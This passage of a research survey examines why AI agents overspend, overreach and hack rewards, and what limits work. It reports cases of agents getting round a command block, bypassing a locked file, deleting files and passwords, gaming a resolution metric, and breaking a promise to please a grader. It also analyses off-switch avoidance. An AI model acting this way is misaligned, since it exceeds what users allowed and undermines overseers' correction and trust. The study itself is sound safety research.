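These findings seem to conflict with *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey that predicts exploitation will escalate with capability, from padding answers to rewriting tests. Part of the explanation may be that models hack when honest work brings little reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text-based games and found that most hacked more often as the games became harder. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that had stopped hacking during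 training resumed sooner when the experimenters limited the reward for correct solutions. With easier tasks, one of the two models tested never resumed. A more capable agent finds a given task easier and so has less need to cheat, but its principal is likely to give it harder tasks.

Capability can also make new kinds of cheating possible. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models above a certain size, which had also begun to predict what the evaluator would accept. Size also does not make up for a bad reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer safety questions about images. When the reward depended only on outcomes, even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave worse answers in 54.9% of cases. A better reward lowered this to 26.4%, but the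 model still hacked the reward in 11.9% of cases.

### What keeps the loss bounded

An agent can become more capable by searching its existing options more thoroughly or by gaining new ones. If the options stay the same and the worst of them is tolerable, the loss can't exceed the difference between the best and the worst, however bad the proxy is or however powerful the search. The agency models that limit the loss with caps and budgets rely on this. Best-of-n also keeps the options the same, since it only selects among answers the original model might have given.

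Within such limits, a more thorough search keeps helping if extreme scores mostly reflect real quality. This happens when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, when the goal's own tail is heavier than the error's, or when the proxy properly accounts for its uncertainty. If errors are heavy-tailed but unrelated to quality, further search eventually loses the gains from earlier search. If the worst options also have the most extreme errors, further search can leave the principal with the worst available outcome.

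The loss is unbounded only if the agent can make the principal's utility arbitrarily low and its objective leads it in that direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes one way this happens, when the objective omits something that can decline indefinitely. New abilities can create this danger by letting the agent bring about much worse outcomes. A principal can sometimes limit the loss without understanding the agent's errors. For example, a shopper with $200 in cash and no access to credit can't lose more than $200 of the household's money, whatever the shopper believes the goods are worth.

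## Why do AI agents overspend and do more than they were asked?

A cash limit caps what an agent can waste, but the agent may still waste all of it. To get better value within the limit, the principal needs to know whether the agent overspends or does extra work because of its preferences, the measure it optimizes or its mistakes. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix one bug, and the agent works for three hours, runs up a $60 bill and rewrites two unrelated files. The agent may have a lasting preference for continuing to improve things, its developer may have trained it on a measure that included passed tests but not the bill, or it may have made a mistake, such as misreading the request.

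If an agent overspends or does more than it was asked because of an error, accurate information should correct the behavior. If it is following a measure, it should behave differently once it expects to be scored another way. A settled inclination should persist in both cases. These explanations can overlap, because training on a poor measure may leave an agent with habits that persist even when it knows the measure no longer applies.

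### What coding agents spend

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning problem.

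Much of that difference comes from the work itself. An agent has to search files and run tests, and at every step the model rereads the whole history of the task. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent that takes 10 steps reads 55,000 tokens, and one that takes 100 steps reads about 5 million. Providers charge less for text that the model has already processed, but when Bai and colleagues broke down the costs for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading was still the largest cost in every phase of the work. A slight tendency to keep working too long can therefore be expensive.

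Comparing runs of the same agent on the same problem gives better evidence of waste. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The second-cheapest runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but success rates rose no further in the more expensive runs, where agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The comparison shows that a higher cost doesn't indicate a better result, but it doesn't show that stopping earlier would have done no harm, because an agent that gets stuck will both spend more and fail more often.

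Agents also used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognize a problem they can't solve. When asked to estimate their token use in advance, all eight models tended to guess too low, and the correlation between their estimates and their actual use was at most 0.39.

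These results favor plain error as the explanation, but the models that spent most on the problems they all solved also spent most on the problems they all failed, so each model seems to have its own usual level of spending. That could reflect a lack of skill. It could also reflect training that gave little weight to limiting spending, in which case thrift would have a low distortion index in Wang and Huang's sense.

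An invented example shows how to tell whether an agent is misjudging its chance of success or giving too little weight to cost. A fix is worth $10 to the user and each attempt costs $1, so another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%. After several failures, the true chance has fallen to 2%. An agent that still believes it is 20% will try again. An agent that knows the true chance but counts only a tenth of the cost will also try again. Their spending looks the same, but the first agent will stop if it is told the true chance, and the second will not.

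Some of the spending results from vague instructions. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five coding tasks, varying how fully the request described the problem and how much the model could think. Cutting a full specification down to a short statement of what the user wanted raised spending by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task, with no measurable effect on how often the agent succeeded. When the request included the solution, the run cost 5% to 19% as much as with the full specification, so most of the money went on finding out what to do. A perfectly aligned agent would also have spent more after a vaguer request, so the extra spending reflects poor information and is weak evidence about the agent's objective.

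Smékal also found that average spending rose from about $0.12 per run at the lowest thinking setting to $0.56 at the highest. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time across all settings, so the extra thinking can't have added much on those tasks, and here the person who chooses the setting causes the overspending.

### What users report

Users often learn the cost too late to object. Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, said that people see the token costs only after everything is done (Smith, 2026, *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*). *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The study sorted the posts by which of 18 parts of the agent they discussed and by whether the agent had given users what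 they cared about. Resource accounting did worst, with users satisfied in only 35.3% of posts about it, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well the agent had done its task.

Users also seldom mention cost when they give an agent a task. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, give the example of a user who asks for the best app possible with certain features. The user certainly cares about the bill, but an agent that spends freely is still doing what the request says. The paper also includes anecdotes from colleagues, one of them about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. In these cases the user failed to convey a goal, just as nobody wrote down the mover's duty to leave the vase intact. An agent that overspends because nobody mentioned cost should spend less once the user mentions it, whereas an agent trained to ignore cost may not.

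In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, excluding complaints that the agent lacked the ability to do it. This left 6,623 failures in 23 categories, some of which directly concern excess.

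| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Used far more resources than the task needed | 603 | 9.1% |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Passed a check but missed its point | 127 | 1.9% |
| Asked for permission it didn't need | 81 | 1.2% |

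Reports of agents working too long or using too many resources outnumber reports of agents stopping early by more than five to one. Random errors about how long to work should be more evenly balanced, so the imbalance suggests a bias toward excess. But people post about failures that annoy them, such as those that lead to a large bill. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of the failures, and they rated stopping early as less serious than most of the others. There was also almost no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it. The counts show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how common they are.

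The 301 reports of stopping early count against a general preference for working, because an agent with that preference would not hand back a half-finished job. A poor measure of success could produce both overwork and underwork if the same agent earned credit for passing tests, however long that took, and for reporting success on work that nobody checked. Simple error could also produce both. An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations by varying whether the agent expects anyone to inspect the last part of a job. If the agent stops early mainly when it expects no inspection, the poor measure is the more likely cause.

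Individual reports can be easier to interpret. One user described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times, which looks like a malfunction, since an agent that liked working would not have tried to stop. Another described an agent that was judged by a proxy, how quickly it resolved support requests, and so began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed it. Cases like the second make up only 1.9% of the failures, but they may be hard to notice because the agent's figures look good.

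### Buying for a user who seems rich

An agent can also overspend by choosing expensive products. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programs to 32 invented users. The users made identical requests but differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighborhoods, which the agents could look up or infer from the user's email. The agents always chose five options from the same list of 200. Across about 325,000 trials, eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users.

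The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, which on average recommended flights costing $198 more to wealthy users than to poor ones, and insurance costing $284 more per month. The figures for GPT-5.5 were $92 and $122. Hiding the user's finances nearly closed the gap for flights, while hiding other details usually left it in place and sometimes widened it.

A wealthy traveler may well prefer a more comfortable seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that a higher price is not necessarily a loss to the user. Overspending is easier to identify when the user asks for the cheapest option. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides cost.

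The agents seem to have been guessing what each user would like. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, the flights they recommended were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones, which doesn't fit a general preference for expensive products. When users asked for the cheapest option, some agents let the guess override the instruction. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that this user would find acceptable, which would be a plain error. Training could also have encouraged this guessing if the people who rated the model's answers liked personalized ones, but the experiment didn't examine training.

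Priyanshu and colleagues also set a maximum price in dollars, and with most of the capable models the gap came close to zero. This is only weak evidence that the agents had misunderstood the vague word "cheapest", because the maximum excluded about three quarters of the options and left little room for a gap whatever the cause. A better test would set no maximum and have the user explain that comfort is worth nothing on this trip and only the price matters. Agents that had misread "cheapest" would then recommend the same flights to everyone, so a remaining gap would suggest a habit of tailoring advice to wealth.

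### Changes that nobody requested

Developers report that their models sometimes exceed their instructions. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's risks and testing, that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects examples from several developers. A version of GPT-5.6 copied access tokens, which work like passwords, to another machine to restart a stalled job. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a command by giving the command another name. Moonshot called its Kimi K3 excessively proactive and guessed that training on long tasks was the cause. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly in several incidents.

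Overreach doesn't always increase as models become more capable. OpenAI found that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and office work, such as making unauthorized purchases or deleting data.

Lim and Neo measured overreach in three models. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had the tested model continue each one, while another AI model played the user and supplied the results of the tested model's commands. They scored only what the tested model did after the cut. Starting from real sessions made the tests hard to recognize. None of the 900 trials contained a statement by the model that it was being tested, and only five contained any hint of suspicion.

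In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these changes were trivial, such as edits to code comments. Average overreach across all scenarios was low, at about 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

A question can be an indirect request, so an agent that responds to "why is this slow?" by making the code faster may be guessing that the user wants a fix. In one session, Kimi K3 reasoned that the user probably wanted an explanation and possibly a change, and then made the change. This could be a misreading, or a habit from training on tasks that rewarded only finished code. Explicitly asking for an answer and no edits would help to distinguish between these explanations.

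In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains junk and an old file with the only copy of important passwords. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords. On 76 paired tasks, Qu and colleagues compared requests that spelled out what the agent could touch with otherwise identical requests that did not. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) made a similar comparison on 128 tasks for each of three products. Lim and Neo made one in a scenario where the agent needed to edit a file locked against changes. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent went too far.

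| Agent | Test | Limit not stated | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with GLM-4.6 | 76 paired tasks | 17.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 | 76 paired tasks | 21.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 76 paired tasks | 15.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | 128 tasks | 10% | 0% |
| Codex | 128 tasks | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen Code | 128 tasks | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Locked file | 94% | 0% |
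| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Locked file | at least 87% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Locked file | at least 87% | 13% |

Stating the limit stopped most of the overreach, which is evidence against a strong preference for extra work. In the tests with 128 tasks, it also raised the share of tasks that ended exactly as they should have from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. These agents had apparently made mistakes because they didn't know what they were supposed to do. Without a stated rule, an agent may also mistake a locked file for a fault that it should repair.

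However, the size of the effect depends on the tasks. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 tasks by hand. In their main set of 500 scenarios, which varied several other features at once, stating the limit made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for Claude Code with GLM-4.6, the one combination they checked.

A stated limit tells the agent what the user wants, but it also suggests what anyone judging the work would check. An agent that pursued only a high score would obey the limit too, so these results can't show whether agents go too far by mistake or because they are pursuing a measure. Qu and colleagues also worry that an agent given a written list of limits may match its actions to the list without learning to infer what it is allowed to do.

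Kimi K3's behavior with the locked file is harder to explain by ignorance. The instructions told it not to edit locked files or change their permissions, but in 13 of 100 sessions it tried to get past the lock anyway. In one session it called the rule a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it." In another it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put the change in a different file. The second case looks like carelessness, but the first suggests that the model gave finishing the task more weight than the rule. Moonshot's guess about long tasks would explain this, since a model that is rewarded for finishing may learn to treat every obstacle as something to overcome.

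Qu and colleagues found that the product built around a model affected overreach more than the choice of model did. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of scenarios when it ran in Claude Code and in 1.1% when it ran in OpenHands, which pauses to ask the user before continuing. The model's inclinations were presumably the same in both products, so the difference lies in what each let it do without asking. A low rate of overreach in a cautious product is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has learned restraint.

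Agents can also do damage through simple mistakes. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model wiped users' home directories in a handful of cases because it got the command for redirecting a setting to a temporary folder wrong. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, which is plausible because deleting the files served neither the task nor any likely measure of it. If OpenAI is right, giving the model a correct way to set up a temporary folder should stop the deletions without changing its objective.

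### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about training. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

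Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what it believed about each. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a certain style of code and users who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so neither copy had any behavior to imitate. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

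The documents have to include both the grader's preference and the users' preference. If a model learned only that the grader liked a certain style, it might adopt that style because it assumed that users liked it too. Stating the grader's preference in a request would not work well either, because models may recognize that they are being tested. In one such case, GPT-5.5 submitted the code that users preferred because it suspected that it was being tested on whether it would do so.

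Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

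In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the model had a fixed tendency to finish tasks, the rates in both columns would have been similar. Instead, the late version kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Error is also a poor explanation, because the model sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before siding with the grader. Of the evidence on AI agents discussed here, this most strongly supports the view that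 the measure is the cause.

This evidence comes from unreleased versions of an old OpenAI model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested. Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward.

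Reward-seeking doesn't by itself make a model overspend or do unrequested work. A reward-seeking model will overspend if it believes the grader ignores token use, but will be frugal if it believes the grader counts every token. It will add unrequested features if it expects them to earn points, and stop early if it expects nobody to check the rest. To blame overspending on reward-seeking, one would have to show that spending changes with the model's beliefs about the grader.

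Højmark and colleagues did not measure spending, but researchers could use their method to do so. One copy of a model would learn that the grader rewards low token use while users want thorough work at any cost. The other copy would learn that the grader rewards thorough work at any cost while users want low token use. If the first copy spent less on the same problems, reward-seeking would explain at least part of the overspending. Researchers could then give both copies a running total of their costs and an accurate estimate of their chance of success. Any further drop in spending would suggest that the model had been misjudging one or both. Overspending that remained after both changes would be the best candidate for a settled inclination, although it might still have come from training that ignored cost. To find out, a developer would have to retrain the model with a penalty for every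 token it uses.

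## Which limits on a misaligned delegate work?

A principal can correct an agent's objective, for example by training it with a penalty for every token. The principal can also restrict the agent's choices, weaken its search for high-scoring options, or keep the decision for itself. Each remedy works only under certain conditions, which differ mainly in what the principal has to know.

### Charging for resources and setting budgets

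An agent that ignores part of a cost will choose correctly if it faces an added charge equal to the part it ignores. In the earlier coding example, fixing the bug is worth $10 and each attempt costs $1, but the agent counts only a tenth of that cost. An extra charge of 90 cents per attempt, which the agent counts in full, makes it stop when its chance of success falls below 10%, as the user would. Whoever sets the charge needs to know how much of the cost the agent ignores, but not what the fix is worth or how likely the next attempt is to succeed. A developer can subtract the charge from the reward during training, but a user can only state it in the instructions, which won't help if the agent disregards them.

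A charge won't stop an agent that badly overestimates its chance of success. If each attempt costs $1, a hard budget of $5 stops the agent after five attempts, whatever it believes or wants. But the budget would also block a sixth attempt that had an even chance of success, although that attempt would be worth $5.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that usage limits also waste money when an agent runs out of tokens halfway through a job. They describe 2026 experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen on dividing a fixed budget among the stages of a project, such as planning, writing and testing code. In one version, an AI agent divided the budget itself. In the other, the agent only estimated how much quality each amount would buy at each stage, and an ordinary optimization algorithm used those estimates to divide the budget. The algorithm preserved more of the quality that an unlimited budget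 would have bought. Its advantage grew as the budget shrank from 80% to 30% of what an unconstrained run had spent, and as the projects became harder. This suggests that the agents were better at estimating what spending would achieve than at acting on their estimates.

Pressure to save tokens can also go too far. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, attributed a decline in the tool's work on complex engineering tasks to two changes meant to reduce token use. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium.

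The company that sells the agent also has incentives, since it profits from long answers if it charges by the token and from answers that are cheap to produce if it charges a flat subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen favor paying for results and give an example in which the user can't see which of three models wrote an answer. The user pays $0.03 for any long answer, has a costly evaluator check the short ones, and pays $0.47 for each that passes. In calculations based on data from three old OpenAI models, this contract gave the provider a reason to use the best model and left the user 14% better off than the best contract without selective checks. The calculations assume the provider doesn't change the length of each model's answers, so padding answers to collect the $0.03 would undermine the result.

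### Choosing at random among good ordinary actions

Budgets limit what an agent can spend, but a cheap action can still be disastrous. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit how hard the agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take and the probability of each. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely actions, of which 100 are disastrous, and q is 0.01. The top 1% contains 1,000 actions. Even if all 100 disasters are among them, the quantilizer picks one only 10% of the time. An agent that maximized the proxy would always pick a disaster if one had the highest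 score.

A quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of ordinary behavior, however wrong the proxy is. The table shows the tradeoff when ordinary behavior has an expected harm of 0.001, assuming proxy scores follow a bell curve.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score (standard deviations above ordinary) | Limit on expected harm |
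|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each step down the table multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the score than the step before. Mild selection is therefore a much better tradeoff than strong selection unless ordinary behavior is extremely safe.

The bound applies only to harm, not to harm minus benefits. Suppose that 99% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1, which the proxy ignores, and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 99.1. The hidden effects average −0.001, so ordinary behavior looks almost harmless. But if the costly actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that when the principal knows only the average of these hidden effects, the guarantee requires a limit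 on how good they can be. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of ordinary behavior has a guarantee.

If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total stays within 1/q times the ordinary total. But the bound weakens further when harm depends on a particular combination of decisions, as when a series of individually harmless purchases gives the buyer control of a market. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.5 can make such a combination 1,024 times as likely as ordinary behavior would. Quantilizing the whole plan at once avoids this, but there are usually far too many plans to rank.

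Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. A car that was meant to drive to a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, a robot that was meant to walk earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the proxy exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. However, only the robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating human players, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where quantilizers did worse than imitation, so it was a poor guide to where the method would help.

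*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base distribution comes from. Records of human behavior are an obvious source for familiar tasks, but they offer little help when an AI system has abilities that no person has had, and those abilities are often the reason for delegating to it.

### Aiming for a target

An aspiration-based agent tries to hit a target on average, such as 40 sandwiches for an office lunch, rather than maximize anything. If one caterer delivers 30 sandwiches and another 60, the agent chooses the first with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓. When a task takes several steps, the agent works out the lowest and highest totals it can still reach after each step, and adjusts its remaining target to fit. It will hit the target on average if its model of the world is correct and the target is feasible. An instruction to get *at least* 40 sandwiches would be weaker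 protection, because an agent could satisfy it by ordering as many as possible.

An agent can meet a target on average and still produce extreme results. If told to return the Earth's mean temperature to an earlier level, it could choose at random, with suitable odds, between causing an ice age and runaway warming. Designers therefore need further rules that favor moderate and predictable actions. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to targets for several quantities at once, which would let the office specify a price as well as a number. Anything without a target remains unprotected, and an agent with a modest target may still take drastic steps if it expects people to stop it from reaching it.

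A target of 10 units would also have solved the advertising problem, whatever the agent's distortion, but a principal who knew that 10 was right would have had little need for the agent's judgment. Targets are more useful when the principal knows what result it wants but needs help achieving it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that making agents optimize less is worthwhile, because it hampers good plans along with bad ones. It suggests shortening the agent's planning horizon instead. In myopic training, the developer never rewards a step for what it leads to much later. An overseer's judgment of whether the step looks sensible replaces that reward. A coding agent then gains nothing from writing weak tests now so that its program can pass them later. In experiments with language models, this training prevented such schemes. It can also discourage a good step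 whose value the overseer fails to see, so it works best when people can judge a plan before seeing its results.

### Penalties for straying from familiar behavior

The usual KL penalty keeps a language model close to a reference policy, normally its original behavior, but it can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the size of the reward prevents this failure. But a limit can introduce a new error when real results are also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a limited reward would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

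Another weakness of the usual penalty is that it compares the actions of the agent and the reference policy in each situation, but small differences in action can add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated system that doses insulin for diabetic patients using a proxy that overweights the drug's price. The system gives only slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy would, yet the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

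Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each situation, and they replace KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. If the agent reaches a situation 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, that situation counts as about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the χ² average. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

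where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy. Suppose the proxy has risen by 1 and χ² is 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.43. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, so the true reward may have fallen.

The χ² penalty also limits the gain from rare, enormous scores if the proxy's variance is finite, because the average proxy score can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. If the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, this bound no longer applies.

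Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulations. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. For the language model, comparing situations is the same as comparing answers.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
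| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, the self-driving cars in the traffic task blocked the entrances to a highway so that cars already on it could go faster. The χ² penalty prevented such disasters and achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic control and insulin dosing, but little of it in the pandemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. A developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess the strength or estimate it from the correlation.

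Any such penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy, including its faults. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the result can be close to the best only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good enough. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), strengthening a KL penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without the stronger penalty had been suppressing reward hacking, and the stronger penalty pulled the model back toward its original mix of honest and dishonest ways to pass the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of graders that make mistakes, likewise finds that a KL penalty alone does not guarantee that hacking will become rarer or that correct answers will remain as common.

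### Agents that doubt their objective

A designer can instead lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward by imagining an adversary who makes the reward worse than expected but pays for departing from what the evidence supports. The resulting score is

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain reward, E is its average over the possibilities, and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose one answer is certainly worth 5 and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12. An agent that goes by averages prefers the second answer, which is worth 6. With β = 2, the cautious score of that answer is only about 1.4, so the agent chooses the safe one.

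*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which a reward model trained to be pessimistic made the KL penalty unnecessary. Without the penalty, the language model could use good answers far from its original behavior that the penalty would have excluded. But pessimism protects only against errors where the reward model is uncertain, so an answer that it overrates with high confidence keeps its high score.

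Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to accept correction. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 6 to its principal and a 30% chance of being worth −8. Going ahead is worth 1.8 on average. If the agent asks first, and the principal knows the plan's value and vetoes it when it is bad, the average rises to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The agent doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, because asking serves its own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2017.

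An agent that is certain the plan is worth 6 gains nothing by asking, and won't ask if doing so takes any effort. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can make an AI system ignore advice. In his example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe plan is always worth 1. The system doesn't know which value is correct for the risky plan and normally listens to the person's advice. But one system in ten has an error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it values the risky plan at 54 when the plan is worth −50. It then goes ahead whatever the person says. This happens in 5% of cases, and the average loss is 2.5, more than the system could gain in all the other cases.

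An off switch doesn't help if the system can decide whether to obey it, because a faulty system calculates that shutting down would forgo 54. If the designers make the switch override the system's decisions, the person can recommend the safe plan and switch off any system that doesn't follow it. The average result is then 0.9. But a faulty system that can avoid the situations where the switch works will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes even sound systems switch themselves off. If the designers instead set that reward equal to what the system would otherwise expect at the switch, the system will still avoid the switch for even the smallest benefit.

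*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an uncertain agent shuts down when it should. Two of these are that the person never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the person has observed. These conditions are hard to meet when the agent's advantage is that it sees things differently from the person. Carey argues that people want an off switch precisely for cases in which the designers made a mistake, so the switch should rely on as few assumptions as possible.

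### A reward that offsets a known bias

A designer who knows which way a model is biased can correct for this by deliberately giving it the wrong reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to a reward and the model then maximizes that reward minus a KL penalty. This resembles firm owners paying their managers for something other than profit, except that the aim here is to counteract the agent's own habits.

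With such a penalty, the model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). In Wang and colleagues' example, β is 1 and the model originally answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer supplies these true values as the reward, the neutral answer's share rises to only 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the designer supplies 0 and 3 instead, the neutral answer's share rises to 69% and average utility is 1.69.

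Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward between 0 and a limit B gives B to answers that the user values above some threshold and 0 to those below it. The correct threshold equals the average utility that the user ends up with, 1.69 in the example, and a designer can estimate it from a sample of the original model's answers. In their tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, this method matched or beat each alternative at least 66% of the time on average.

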